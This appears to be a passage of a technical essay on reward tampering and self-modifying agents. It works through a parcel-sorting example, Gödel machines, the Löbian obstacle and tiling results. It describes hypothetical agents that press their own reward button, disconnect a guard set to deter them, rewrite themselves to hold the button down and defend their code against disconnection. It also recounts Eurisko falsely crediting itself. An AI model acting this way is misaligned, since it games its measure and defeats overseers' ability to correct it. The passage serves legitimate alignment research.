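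The R-agent now has proofs that tampering yields 0 and that working yields 5, so it chooses to work. C is vacuously true, and the guard never has to act.

The threatened reading only has to be below 5, so 4.99 would work as well as 0. But the guard has the same weaknesses as the troll. If someone swaps two seemingly interchangeable lines of the agent's code so that it checks W before T, PA proves A()=T → R()=10, and the agent tampers. The guard also fails if the agent's proofs are in a stronger theory that proves PA consistent, unless the designers rewrite the guard to match.

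The guard also keeps the R-agent without a chicken rule from tampering. If that agent needs a proof before it will work, the spurious proof from before still exists, and it works. If it needs a proof before it will tamper and it found one, it would tamper, and PA could prove this by retracing the run. PA would also prove that the reading is some x greater than 0, which can only be 10. But the reading is 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA would have proved its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem only an inconsistent theory can do. So if PA is consistent, no such proof exists, and the agent works by default without ever concluding that tampering would bring a penalty.

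Casper suggested containing a capable AI system with a troll, and the guard would be a small example of this. But the guard is part of the equipment that produces the reading, so the machine may be able to reach it too. Suppose a third action disconnects the guard and then presses the button, and R() returns 10 unconditionally for that action. PA proves this from the code, and an R-agent that compares all three actions takes the third.

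### Learning by trying both actions

An agent can also estimate each action's payoff from past shifts instead of using proofs. Suppose it explores in one shift out of ten, tossing a coin to choose between W and T, and otherwise takes the action with the higher estimate. It then explores each action in about 5 percent of shifts.

Suppose first that the V-agent sees the parcels and starts with the estimates that the spurious proof would have given it, 1 for tampering and 0 for working. It tampers until it first works by exploring, which takes about 20 shifts on average. That shift yields 5 parcels, and afterwards the agent tampers only when it explores. It then sorts 4.8 parcels per shift on average, because it loses 4 parcels in one shift out of twenty.

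The R-agent learns just as well. If it starts by expecting 5 from working and 0 from tampering, it works until exploration first makes it press the button. It then sees a reading of 10 and tampers in 95 percent of shifts from then on. Its average reading is 9.75, and it sorts 1.2 parcels per shift.

The guard makes no difference to an R-agent that learns only from readings, because every exploratory press still produces a 10. A guard modelled on the exploring agent's troll in *Troll Bridge* would actually penalize tampering, because it would set the reading to 0 whenever exploration led the agent to tamper, about once in twenty shifts.

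Suppose that the V-agent still cares about sorted parcels but sees only the counter. It might consider two hypotheses. Under the first, the counter always shows the number of parcels sorted. Under the second, it does so only when nobody but the supervisor presses the button. Both predict a reading of 5 after working and 10 after tampering, so the agent cannot tell them apart by exploring.

Suppose the agent assigns probability p to the first hypothesis. It then expects tampering to sort 10p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 9p parcels, which is more than 5 if p is above 4/9, or about 44 percent. After a thousand shifts p has not changed, because each reading was equally likely under both hypotheses. An agent that takes the counter at face value has p = 1 and behaves exactly like the R-agent.

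Cohen and colleagues found the same ambiguity, between a message and what it refers to, in an agent that has to infer its goal. The V-agent already has the right goal, but that doesn't help if it only ever sees the message.

The V-agent can prove that tampering results in an average of 3.7 sorted parcels if p is 0.3, but it can't prove what p should be. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that when an agent's goal concerns its environment, any proof about that goal depends on assumed prior probabilities. The book adds that even finding a correlation between actions and observations requires assuming that the agent's memory is reliable.

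Evidence from another source would help, and Demski and Garrabrant describe a way to get it called decoupled reinforcement learning, from earlier work by Everitt and others. In standard reinforcement learning, the feedback about a situation comes from that same situation, so a situation where tampering has corrupted the feedback looks good. In the decoupled version, the feedback comes from somewhere else. For example, the supervisor could count the parcels in the bins after each shift and report the number during the next one. A tampering shift would then get a report of 1, which the first hypothesis can't explain, so p would fall. This would work only if the agent didn't corrupt the reports too, and if it spent enough shifts not tampering for honest reports to reach it.

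### The results together

The table lists what each agent does and, in the cases without a repair, the sentence that Löb's theorem supplies. "Named" means the action that the unrepaired agent needs a proof for.

| goal | repair | key sentence proved | vacuously true part | action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | none, T named | A()=T → V()=1, and A()=W → V()=0 | the part about W | tampers |
| V | none, W named | A()=W → V()=5, and A()=T → V()=0 | the part about T | works |
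| R | none, T named | A()=T → R()=10, and A()=W → R()=0 | the part about W | tampers |
| R | none, W named | A()=W → R()=5, and A()=T → R()=0 | the part about T | works |
| V | chicken rule | A()=W → V()=5, and A()=T → V()=1 | the part about T | works |
| R | chicken rule | A()=T → R()=10, and A()=W → R()=5 | the part about W | tampers |
| R | chicken rule and guard, T checked first | A()=T → R()=0 | all of it | works |
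| R | chicken rule and guard, W checked first | A()=T → R()=10 | none | tampers |
| V | exploration, parcels visible | none | – | learns to work |
| V | exploration, only the counter visible | none | – | tampers if p is above 4/9 |
| R | exploration | none | – | learns to tamper |

Good and bad proofs can both rely on vacuously true sentences. The V-agent with the chicken rule relies on one that describes tampering correctly, while the R-agent that the guard deters relies on one that is misleading.

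### Using a utility function and mentioning it

In a footnote, Demski and Garrabrant suggest that reward tampering may come from a confusion between use and mention. "Boston has a harbour" uses the word "Boston" to talk about a city, while "'Boston' has six letters" mentions the word itself. The agent needs to use its utility function, but something goes wrong when it refers to the function indirectly. They add that this analysis doesn't obviously lead to a remedy.

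To test the suggestion, the example needs a second way to tamper. The counter runs a small program, f, which takes the number of button presses and returns it. Suppose the machine can sort one parcel and then replace f with a program that always returns 10. Three agents with the chicken rule might compare this swap with working and with pressing the button:

| what the agent maximises | work | swap the program | press the button |
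|---|---|---|---|
| whatever the counter's program returns at the end of the shift | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| f, applied to the number of presses | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| parcels sorted | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The first agent mentions its utility function, so it gains from the swap. The second uses f itself, as an observation-utility maximiser does, so it has no reason to swap. The remark explains this kind of tampering, and here it also suggests a fix, which is to have the agent use f itself.

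But the second agent presses the button. It uses f correctly, and the problem is that the presses no longer stand for parcels. One could extend the diagnosis by treating the presses as a name for the parcels and saying that the agent maximises the name instead of the parcels. The fix would then be to write a utility function about parcels, which is the difficult task the designers were trying to avoid.

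The remark doesn't explain why the V-agent tampers without a repair. That agent uses its utility function in the fullest sense, since V() is written into its world program and refers directly to parcels. It tampers because of how it compares its actions, and no change to its utility function would correct that.

Demski and Garrabrant also consider Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people or machines optimise for the measure. In the "causal" form, the measure and the target are correlated, but raising the measure doesn't raise the target. In the "extremal" form, they agree for typical actions but differ at the highest scores. The button fits both descriptions. Demski and Garrabrant leave open whether tampering is one of their forms of Goodhart's law or something separate.

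Quantilization is a partial remedy for the extremal form. In the parcel sorter's case, the designers start from behaviour they trust on average, such as the record of a human operator who pressed the button in one shift out of 1,000 and worked in the others. The agent ranks these shifts by their readings and imitates one at random from the top tenth. The tampering shifts all fall in the top tenth, so the agent tampers in 1 percent of shifts, whereas an R-agent that maximises the reading always tampers.

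Each tampering shift inflates the count by 9, so the quantilizing agent's reading exceeds the number of parcels it sorts by 0.09 on average. This equals the limit Demski and Garrabrant give, which is the average error of the trusted behaviour (0.009) divided by the fraction the agent chooses from (0.1). With a smaller fraction, the agent would pursue high readings harder and tamper more often. Demski and Garrabrant also warn that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds a new agent.

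## Whether such an agent would rewrite its own code or its goal

In the worked example, the parcel sorter chose between working and tampering for one shift, and its code did not change. A machine that can write to its own memory can also replace the program that makes its later choices, including the part that defines its goal. Whether a proof-based agent would do this depends on what it has to prove first.

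### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that rewrites itself as soon as it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Its initial software has two parts, a problem solver and a proof searcher. The problem solver interacts with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The proof searcher tests programs that generate proofs, looking for a proof that justifies a change to the software. The change can affect any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

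The software contains the axioms the searcher reasons from. They describe:

1. the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the machine's state
2. the value of certain inputs, and the costs of computing and acting
3. whatever the designers know about how the environment responds to the machine's outputs
4. arithmetic, probability and the handling of strings
5. the machine's initial state, including the text of its own software
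6. the utility function, u

The machine can also read part of its own memory and add the contents to a proof as a theorem. Schmidhuber includes this ability because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it returns.

A typical utility function for the machine is the reward it can expect over the rest of its life:

```
u(s, Env) = expected value of  r(t) + r(t+1) + ... + r(T)
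```

Here s is the machine's state, Env the environment's state, t the present time and T the end of the machine's life. Each r is a reward input, a number that enters the machine's memory from outside. In one of Schmidhuber's sample axioms, the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular bits are both 1, and only external inputs can change those bits.

Before it runs a rewriting program, the machine must prove a "target theorem". A single bit, the switchbit, determines whether the program runs:

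```
u(s with switchbit = 1, Env)  >  u(s with switchbit = 0, Env)
```

The right-hand side is the value of leaving the software alone and searching further, including the value of any better rewrite the search would find later. Schmidhuber concludes that if the axioms are consistent, the machine never makes a rewrite when waiting for another would have been better. But this conclusion depends on the target theorem being true, so it requires sound axioms, not just consistent ones.

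The target theorem compares two states that differ in one bit. It isn't a material conditional, so leaving the switchbit at 0 doesn't make a claim about switching vacuously true, which blocks the usual spurious proof. Here the machine resembles the agent that reasons about altered copies of itself. Like that agent, it also fails to account for twins, because Env is the same on both sides of the comparison.

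### A new goal and a held-down button

Suppose the parcel sorter is a Gödel machine with 1,000 time steps left. Each press of the supervisor's button sets the two reward bits to 11 for one step. A parcel lands in the right bin every ten steps, so the machine expects 100 presses and a total reward of 300.

The machine could replace u with a function that always returns the highest possible value. But the target theorem uses the machine's current u, so only the number of presses that follow matters, not the values the new function would return. After the replacement, the machine could never again prove that one option has higher utility than another, so it would keep its present problem solver and miss any later improvement. This is no gain under the current u, so sound axioms don't prove that it is.

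Schmidhuber also allows a relaxed target theorem, with ≥ in place of >. A machine with the constant function would then accept any rewrite it found, because every option would have the same utility, and it might soon stop sorting. That future has low utility under the old u, so the machine, like the realistic agents of Everitt and colleagues, again has no reason to replace u with the constant function.

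This protection is limited, because the machine keeps u only as long as keeping it is best by the standard of u. Suppose the axioms include a promise by the supervisor to press twice per parcel if the machine adopts a different goal. Adopting that goal could then bring more reward inputs, and the machine could prove this.

Another rewrite replaces the problem solver with a short program that holds the machine's arm on the button. Suppose the arm is already there, holding the button down sets the bits to 11 at every step, and no parcel is due in the next step. If the machine makes the rewrite now, it will receive 3,000. If it waits even one step, it can receive at most 2,997, whatever rewrites it finds later. Both numbers follow from the axioms about the hardware, the rewards and the environment. The target theorem therefore has a short proof, and once the machine finds it, it starts holding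 down the button.

An axiom that only external inputs can change the reward bits doesn't prevent this, because the press reaches the machine from outside. u also doesn't distinguish a press by the supervisor from a press by the arm. Schmidhuber's example of an easily proved target theorem has the same form. He imagines a machine in a long, unrewarded set-up phase, in an environment where repeatedly pressing a lever would earn the most reward. A short proof shows that the machine should stop setting up and press the lever. Pressing the lever is the machine's task here, but the proof would be the same if the lever were a way around the task.

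Schmidhuber's theorem covers any utility function that someone can formalize, so the designers could write a u that counts parcels. The machine would then gain nothing by holding down the button. But the designers would first have to write V() from the worked example in terms of the machine's axioms about its environment.

### Whether a self-improving system would protect its goal

Yampolskiy's *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014) surveys ways a machine might tamper with its reward. He concludes that tampering remains an unsolved problem for rational, self-improving systems above a certain level of ability, although many people believe such systems would choose not to tamper. They usually rely on the argument about replacing u, that a system will judge any change of goal by the goal it already has.

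Yampolskiy's two historical examples come from Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat built in the late 1970s to make discoveries by changing its own rules and goals. Lenat would leave it running overnight and often find in the morning that it had shut itself off. It had changed its rules so that making no errors counted as much as making discoveries, and a program that does nothing makes no errors. On another occasion, one of its rules looked for highly rated rules and listed itself among the rules that had proposed them, which earned it a very high rating even though it had contributed nothing.

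The shutdowns are weak evidence against the argument for goal protection. As Lenat tells the story, Eurisko then judged its behaviour by the changed rules, like the agents that Everitt and colleagues call hedonistic. A Gödel machine would have had to prove that doing nothing was better by the old rules. The rule that claimed credit for others' work is a harder case, because it left the standard alone and changed the record that Eurisko evaluated. A proof requirement does not prevent this if u is defined in terms of the record.

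Lenat solved his problem by separating the code that evaluated Eurisko's rules from the code that Eurisko could change. Yampolskiy expects this to work for early systems, but he thinks a superintelligent one would break through the barrier, get someone else to do so, or put pressure on its designers. He also rejects a reward function that resets itself after a short time, since the system could make the same edit again. These objections apply only to a system that already has a reason to change its reward function. A system that judges plans by its present function has no such reason. Yampolskiy also reports that Bill Hibbard expects agents whose utility functions refer to the real world to resist tampering better.

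The two sides are mostly discussing different changes. The optimists are right that a system that judges by its present goal has no direct reason to replace that goal, but as Yampolskiy points out, this doesn't stop it from seizing the source of its reward.

One of his scenarios does challenge the optimists' argument directly. An agent may learn that its whole model of the world was wrong, and its utility function may not apply to the better model. Suppose the sorter's V() counts objects in a model of the warehouse, and the sorter adopts a new model that doesn't contain those objects. It then needs a new V(), but it can't use the old one to choose among the candidates.

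### The Löbian obstacle

The program that holds down the button does no reasoning, so the machine can work out exactly what that program will do. But most useful rewrites would produce a machine that keeps reasoning and makes choices its predecessor can't foresee. Schmidhuber points out that a proof of the target theorem also covers all later rewrites that the current one leads to. If the successor also acts on proofs, the original machine must therefore show that those proofs lead to good actions.

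Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in a 2013 paper on "tiling" agents, which approve successors built like themselves, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. Their agent is the one that doesn't rank its options and needs only a proof that its action achieves a goal, G. Suppose its proofs are in PA, and it is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same theory. For each action b, let P be the sentence "if the successor takes b, then G". The agent would like to argue as follows:

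1. If the successor takes b, then □P. This follows from the successor's code.
2. □P → P. What the successor has proved is true.
3. So if the successor takes b, then P is true, and G is achieved.

If the agent could make this argument for every action b, it could approve the successor without knowing what the successor will do. But by Löb's theorem, PA proves line 2 only for actions where it already proves P.

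Suppose the goal G is that every parcel gets delivered, and the action b is burning the parcels. If PA is sound, the successor never finds a proof of P and never burns the parcels. But if PA proved line 2 for this action, it would also prove P, and the successor could find that proof and burn the parcels. So a sound PA can't prove line 2 for every action a successor might consider, which is known as the Löbian obstacle.

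If the agent instead proved P separately for each action, or worked through the successor's entire run in advance, it would be doing the successor's thinking itself, which defeats the purpose of building a more capable successor. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) adopts Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's "Vingean principle", which rules this out by requiring a result about trust to allow for a successor whose actions the agent can't predict.

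A person who trusts PA accepts line 2 at once and can approve the successor, but the agent can't, because all its proofs are in PA. This obstacle is a counterexample to Schmidhuber's argument that Gödel's limits on proof should not worry anyone because humans can't do much either when a rewrite's usefulness has no proof.

### Self-modification inside the environment

Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), put the obstacle into a more general model. They start from a framework by Orseau and Ring in which the agent's future versions are part of its environment. The agent makes one observation and takes one action, which determines both what it does in the world and what program runs next. An agent that keeps the same code is therefore also choosing a successor.

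The agent has three components:

- A fallback policy gives a default action for each observation. It could be to do nothing.
- A suggester, which may be clever but which nobody fully trusts, proposes a different action together with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's.
- A verifier checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the proposed action, and otherwise it takes the fallback.

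Anyone who trusts the theory can see that this agent does at least as well as its fallback policy. Suppose the suggester proposes replacing the agent with a new one of the same design. This requires a proof that the new fallback policy would do at least as well as the old one, and that the new agent will do at least as well as its own fallback policy. Fallenstein and Soares treat the first claim as an assumption about the environment. The second holds if the new agent only departs from its fallback policy when the other action is at least as good, but the old agent knows only that the new one will have a proof of this, so it again needs □P → P.

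If the theory proved □P → P for every sentence P of this kind, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove that every possible action is at least as good as the new fallback, which would make the fallback provably the worst policy.

The model also includes the case where the boundary between agent and environment breaks down, so that the agent's next behaviour isn't the output of its program. It assigns this case a probability and a single expected utility, which keeps the calculation simple but leaves out how the breakdown might happen and who might cause it.

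A Gödel machine is close to a special case of this agent, in which the fallback is to stay the same and continue searching. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the machine can't prove its own theory is consistent, so it can't show that the proofs of a successor using the same theory are reliable. They also find that it can't show that staying the same would be worse. It can't rule out that its theory is inconsistent, in which case the unchanged machine might accept a proof of anything and, by luck, adopt the best possible policy.

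Neither difficulty applies to the program that holds down the parcel sorter's button. That program doesn't act on proofs, so its reliability doesn't depend on any theory. After a step of waiting, no policy can earn more than 2,997, even with the best luck, so the machine doesn't need a proof of what it would do if left unchanged. The machine can therefore approve a successor that only tampers, even when the Löbian obstacle keeps it from approving one that would sort parcels more intelligently. This is because the tampering program is simple and guarantees the maximum reward. If pressing the button might fail, or if a later rewrite might do better, the machine would again need a proof about its own future searches.

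### The procrastination paradox

Giving the agent the axiom that everything its own theory proves is true does not remove the obstacle, because the resulting theory is inconsistent. The diagonal lemma makes it possible to write such an axiom, even though the theory it refers to includes the axiom itself. But the theory then proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent theory of this kind can do that.

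Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the damage with an agent whose task is to get a button pressed, by anyone and at any time. At each step the agent can press the button, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step with the same code. It reasons that at the next step it will either press the button or have proved that the button will get pressed anyway. The button gets pressed in both cases, so it concludes that waiting does no harm. Because every step is the same, the agent always waits and the button is never pressed.

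In the model, pressing has utility 1 and is the fallback. Waiting has the same utility as the next agent's choice. The next agent will either press, which gives 1, or have a proof that its choice gives at least 1. With the extra axiom, the present agent can treat that proof as reliable, so it proves that waiting is at least as good as pressing. Each agent can rely on the next one in this way, so none of them ever has to press.

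Without the axiom, the agent can't complete this argument, so it takes the fallback and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore see the Löbian obstacle as the way ordinary mathematics avoids the paradox. A good repair must let the agent approve reasonable successors without letting it put off its task forever. The informal version of the reasoning requires only enough trust in a successor, which suggests that replacing proofs with probabilities may not help. Paul Christiano and others built a system that reasons with probabilities to get around the obstacle, and Fallenstein found almost the same paradox in it.

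### Chains of theories

Löb's theorem limits what a theory can prove about itself, but a stronger theory can still prove that a weaker one is reliable. The simplest repair that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discuss uses this fact. Let T₀ be a theory such as PA, and let each later theory be the one before it plus the axioms "if the previous theory proves P, then P" for every P. An agent that uses T₇ can then complete the argument for a successor that uses T₆, because T₇ includes the axiom "if T₆ proves P, then P" for every P.

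The drawback is that each generation has a weaker theory than its predecessor. After seven rewrites the agent uses T₀ and can't justify another rewrite in this way. Starting from a higher number only delays this. The same limit prevents endless procrastination. If each delay leaves the decision to a successor with the next weaker theory, an agent that starts with T₇ can justify at most seven delays this way. The successor that uses T₀ presses the button because there is no weaker theory with which to justify another delay.

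Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is reliable. The theories still become weaker, in the sense that each proves the next one consistent. An agent can therefore justify an unlimited series of rewrites, moving from Tₙ to Tₙ₊₁ with each one.

In exchange, Tₙ guarantees the truth of only some of the sentences Tₙ₊₁ proves. These sentences say that something a computer can check holds at every time, for example that for every t, the AI has not destroyed the world by time t. If such a sentence is false, it can be refuted in a finite time. "Someone will eventually press the button" doesn't have this form, because no finite wait can refute it, so the argument for waiting forever can't use this guarantee.

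A comparison of utilities doesn't obviously have the right form either, since it concerns an infinite future. Fallenstein and Soares give it that form by discounting, so that the utility available after a late enough time is as small as one likes. "Action a is at least as good as the fallback" then means that, for every pair of times t and t′, the utility from a up to t plus the maximum utility available after t is at least the utility from the fallback up to t′. If the utilities and discounts are computable fractions, a computer can check each case, and Tₙ can be used to justify relying on a successor's proof of the whole claim.

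| agent's theory | successor's theory | for which P the agent proves "if the successor's theory proves P, then P" | what it can approve with the argument above |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA | PA | only those it already proves | no successor it can't predict |
| a theory with an axiom that its own theorems are true | the same | all, because the theory is inconsistent | any successor, including a bad one |
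| T₇ in the descending chain | T₆ | all | seven rewrites in a row |
| Tₙ in Fallenstein's sequence | Tₙ₊₁ | those that a finite stretch of time would refute if they were false | unlimited rewrites |

Fallenstein and Soares call these partial solutions and say that finding a satisfying solution remains an open problem. They also could not apply the technique to Gödel machines, because it is hard to prove that staying the same would be worse.

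### Trust between agents that weigh probabilities

Demski and colleagues consider agents that don't rely on proofs. Stuart Armstrong had observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not show that agents reasoning this way would approve successors like themselves. Demski and colleagues sketch results of this kind for updateless decision theory. In their terms, one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other, given the chance. A design tiles if the agent at each moment trusts itself at later moments.

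Their simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. For every policy that includes self-modification, there is another that looks the same from the outside but doesn't modify anything. A robot could pretend to use a soldering iron on its circuits and then behave as the modified robot would have. If payoffs depend only on outward behaviour, the two policies are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything in one computation makes no later decisions that it would need to trust.

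An agent that chooses each action separately is more realistic, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must choose between a red and a green button twice, and its memory of the first choice is erased before the second. It gets 10 dollars for choosing green both times, 5 for choosing red both times, and nothing for a mixture. If it expects its other choice to be red, it chooses red. Such an agent would have a reason to modify itself to choose green.

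A further theorem shows that, when problems like this don't arise, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, which barely satisfies the Vingean principle. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what rule it follows without knowing which actions the rule will select, and that it expects its later choice to be worth as much as the best available option. Demski and colleagues compare this expectation to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They also limit each self-modification to changing a single response, and they require payoffs that don't depend on how the agent thinks. A troll that checks why the agent crossed its bridge would violate the condition on payoffs.

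*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a later note on the same theorem, relaxes the assumption about the later choice. If the agent slightly underestimates the value of that choice, it can prefer self-modification by at most the size of the error, because the rest of the proof doesn't magnify it. The agent will eventually trust itself fully only if the error shrinks to zero for all possible modifications at once as it learns, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

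Demski has since turned to agents that learn. In *Abram Demski*, his page at MATS (a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers), he proposes a model with two logical inductors. One represents human scientific and philosophical progress, and the other represents the progress of AI. The question is when one should trust the other.

Some engineers have stopped requiring a guarantee. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that edit their own code, and presents the method as an approximation of Schmidhuber's machine. Earlier systems preferred to build on the versions with the highest scores on programming benchmarks. Wang and colleagues found that a version's score can be a poor guide to how much later modifications will improve it, so their system estimates that potential instead. Relying on estimates avoids the Löbian obstacle but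 leaves the agent without proof that a rewrite is an improvement.

### What a trusted successor aims at

None of these repairs determines what an agent's goal refers to. In the model of Fallenstein and Soares, the verifier accepts an action if its expected utility is high enough, and the designers define expected utility. If they define it by the parcel sorter's counter, the verifier is supposed to accept a valid proof that pressing the button yields more expected utility. The theorems of Demski and colleagues likewise hold for any utility function. An agent that meets their conditions has no reason to change its goal, whether that goal is sorted parcels or a high count.

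A chain of theories lets a V-agent, which cares about sorted parcels, hand its work to more capable successors and still have a proof that they will serve the same goal. For an R-agent, which cares about the counter, the same proof means that its successors will keep the goal the designers gave it by mistake. Demski and colleagues hope that results about trust will also explain when an AI system would let humans correct it, which they treat as the system trusting the humans. But an R-agent's trust in its successors gives it no reason to trust a supervisor who intends to stop it from pressing the button.

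The repairs to the Löbian obstacle could even make an R-agent's tampering harder to stop. Without them, the agent can still approve a simple program that holds down the button, but that program can't respond when someone comes to disconnect it. Ring and Orseau argued that an agent that has secured its reward may still act in the world to protect its code. A successor that can plan such a defence has to reason, and to approve one by proof, the R-agent must be able to trust that reasoning, which the Löbian obstacle prevents.
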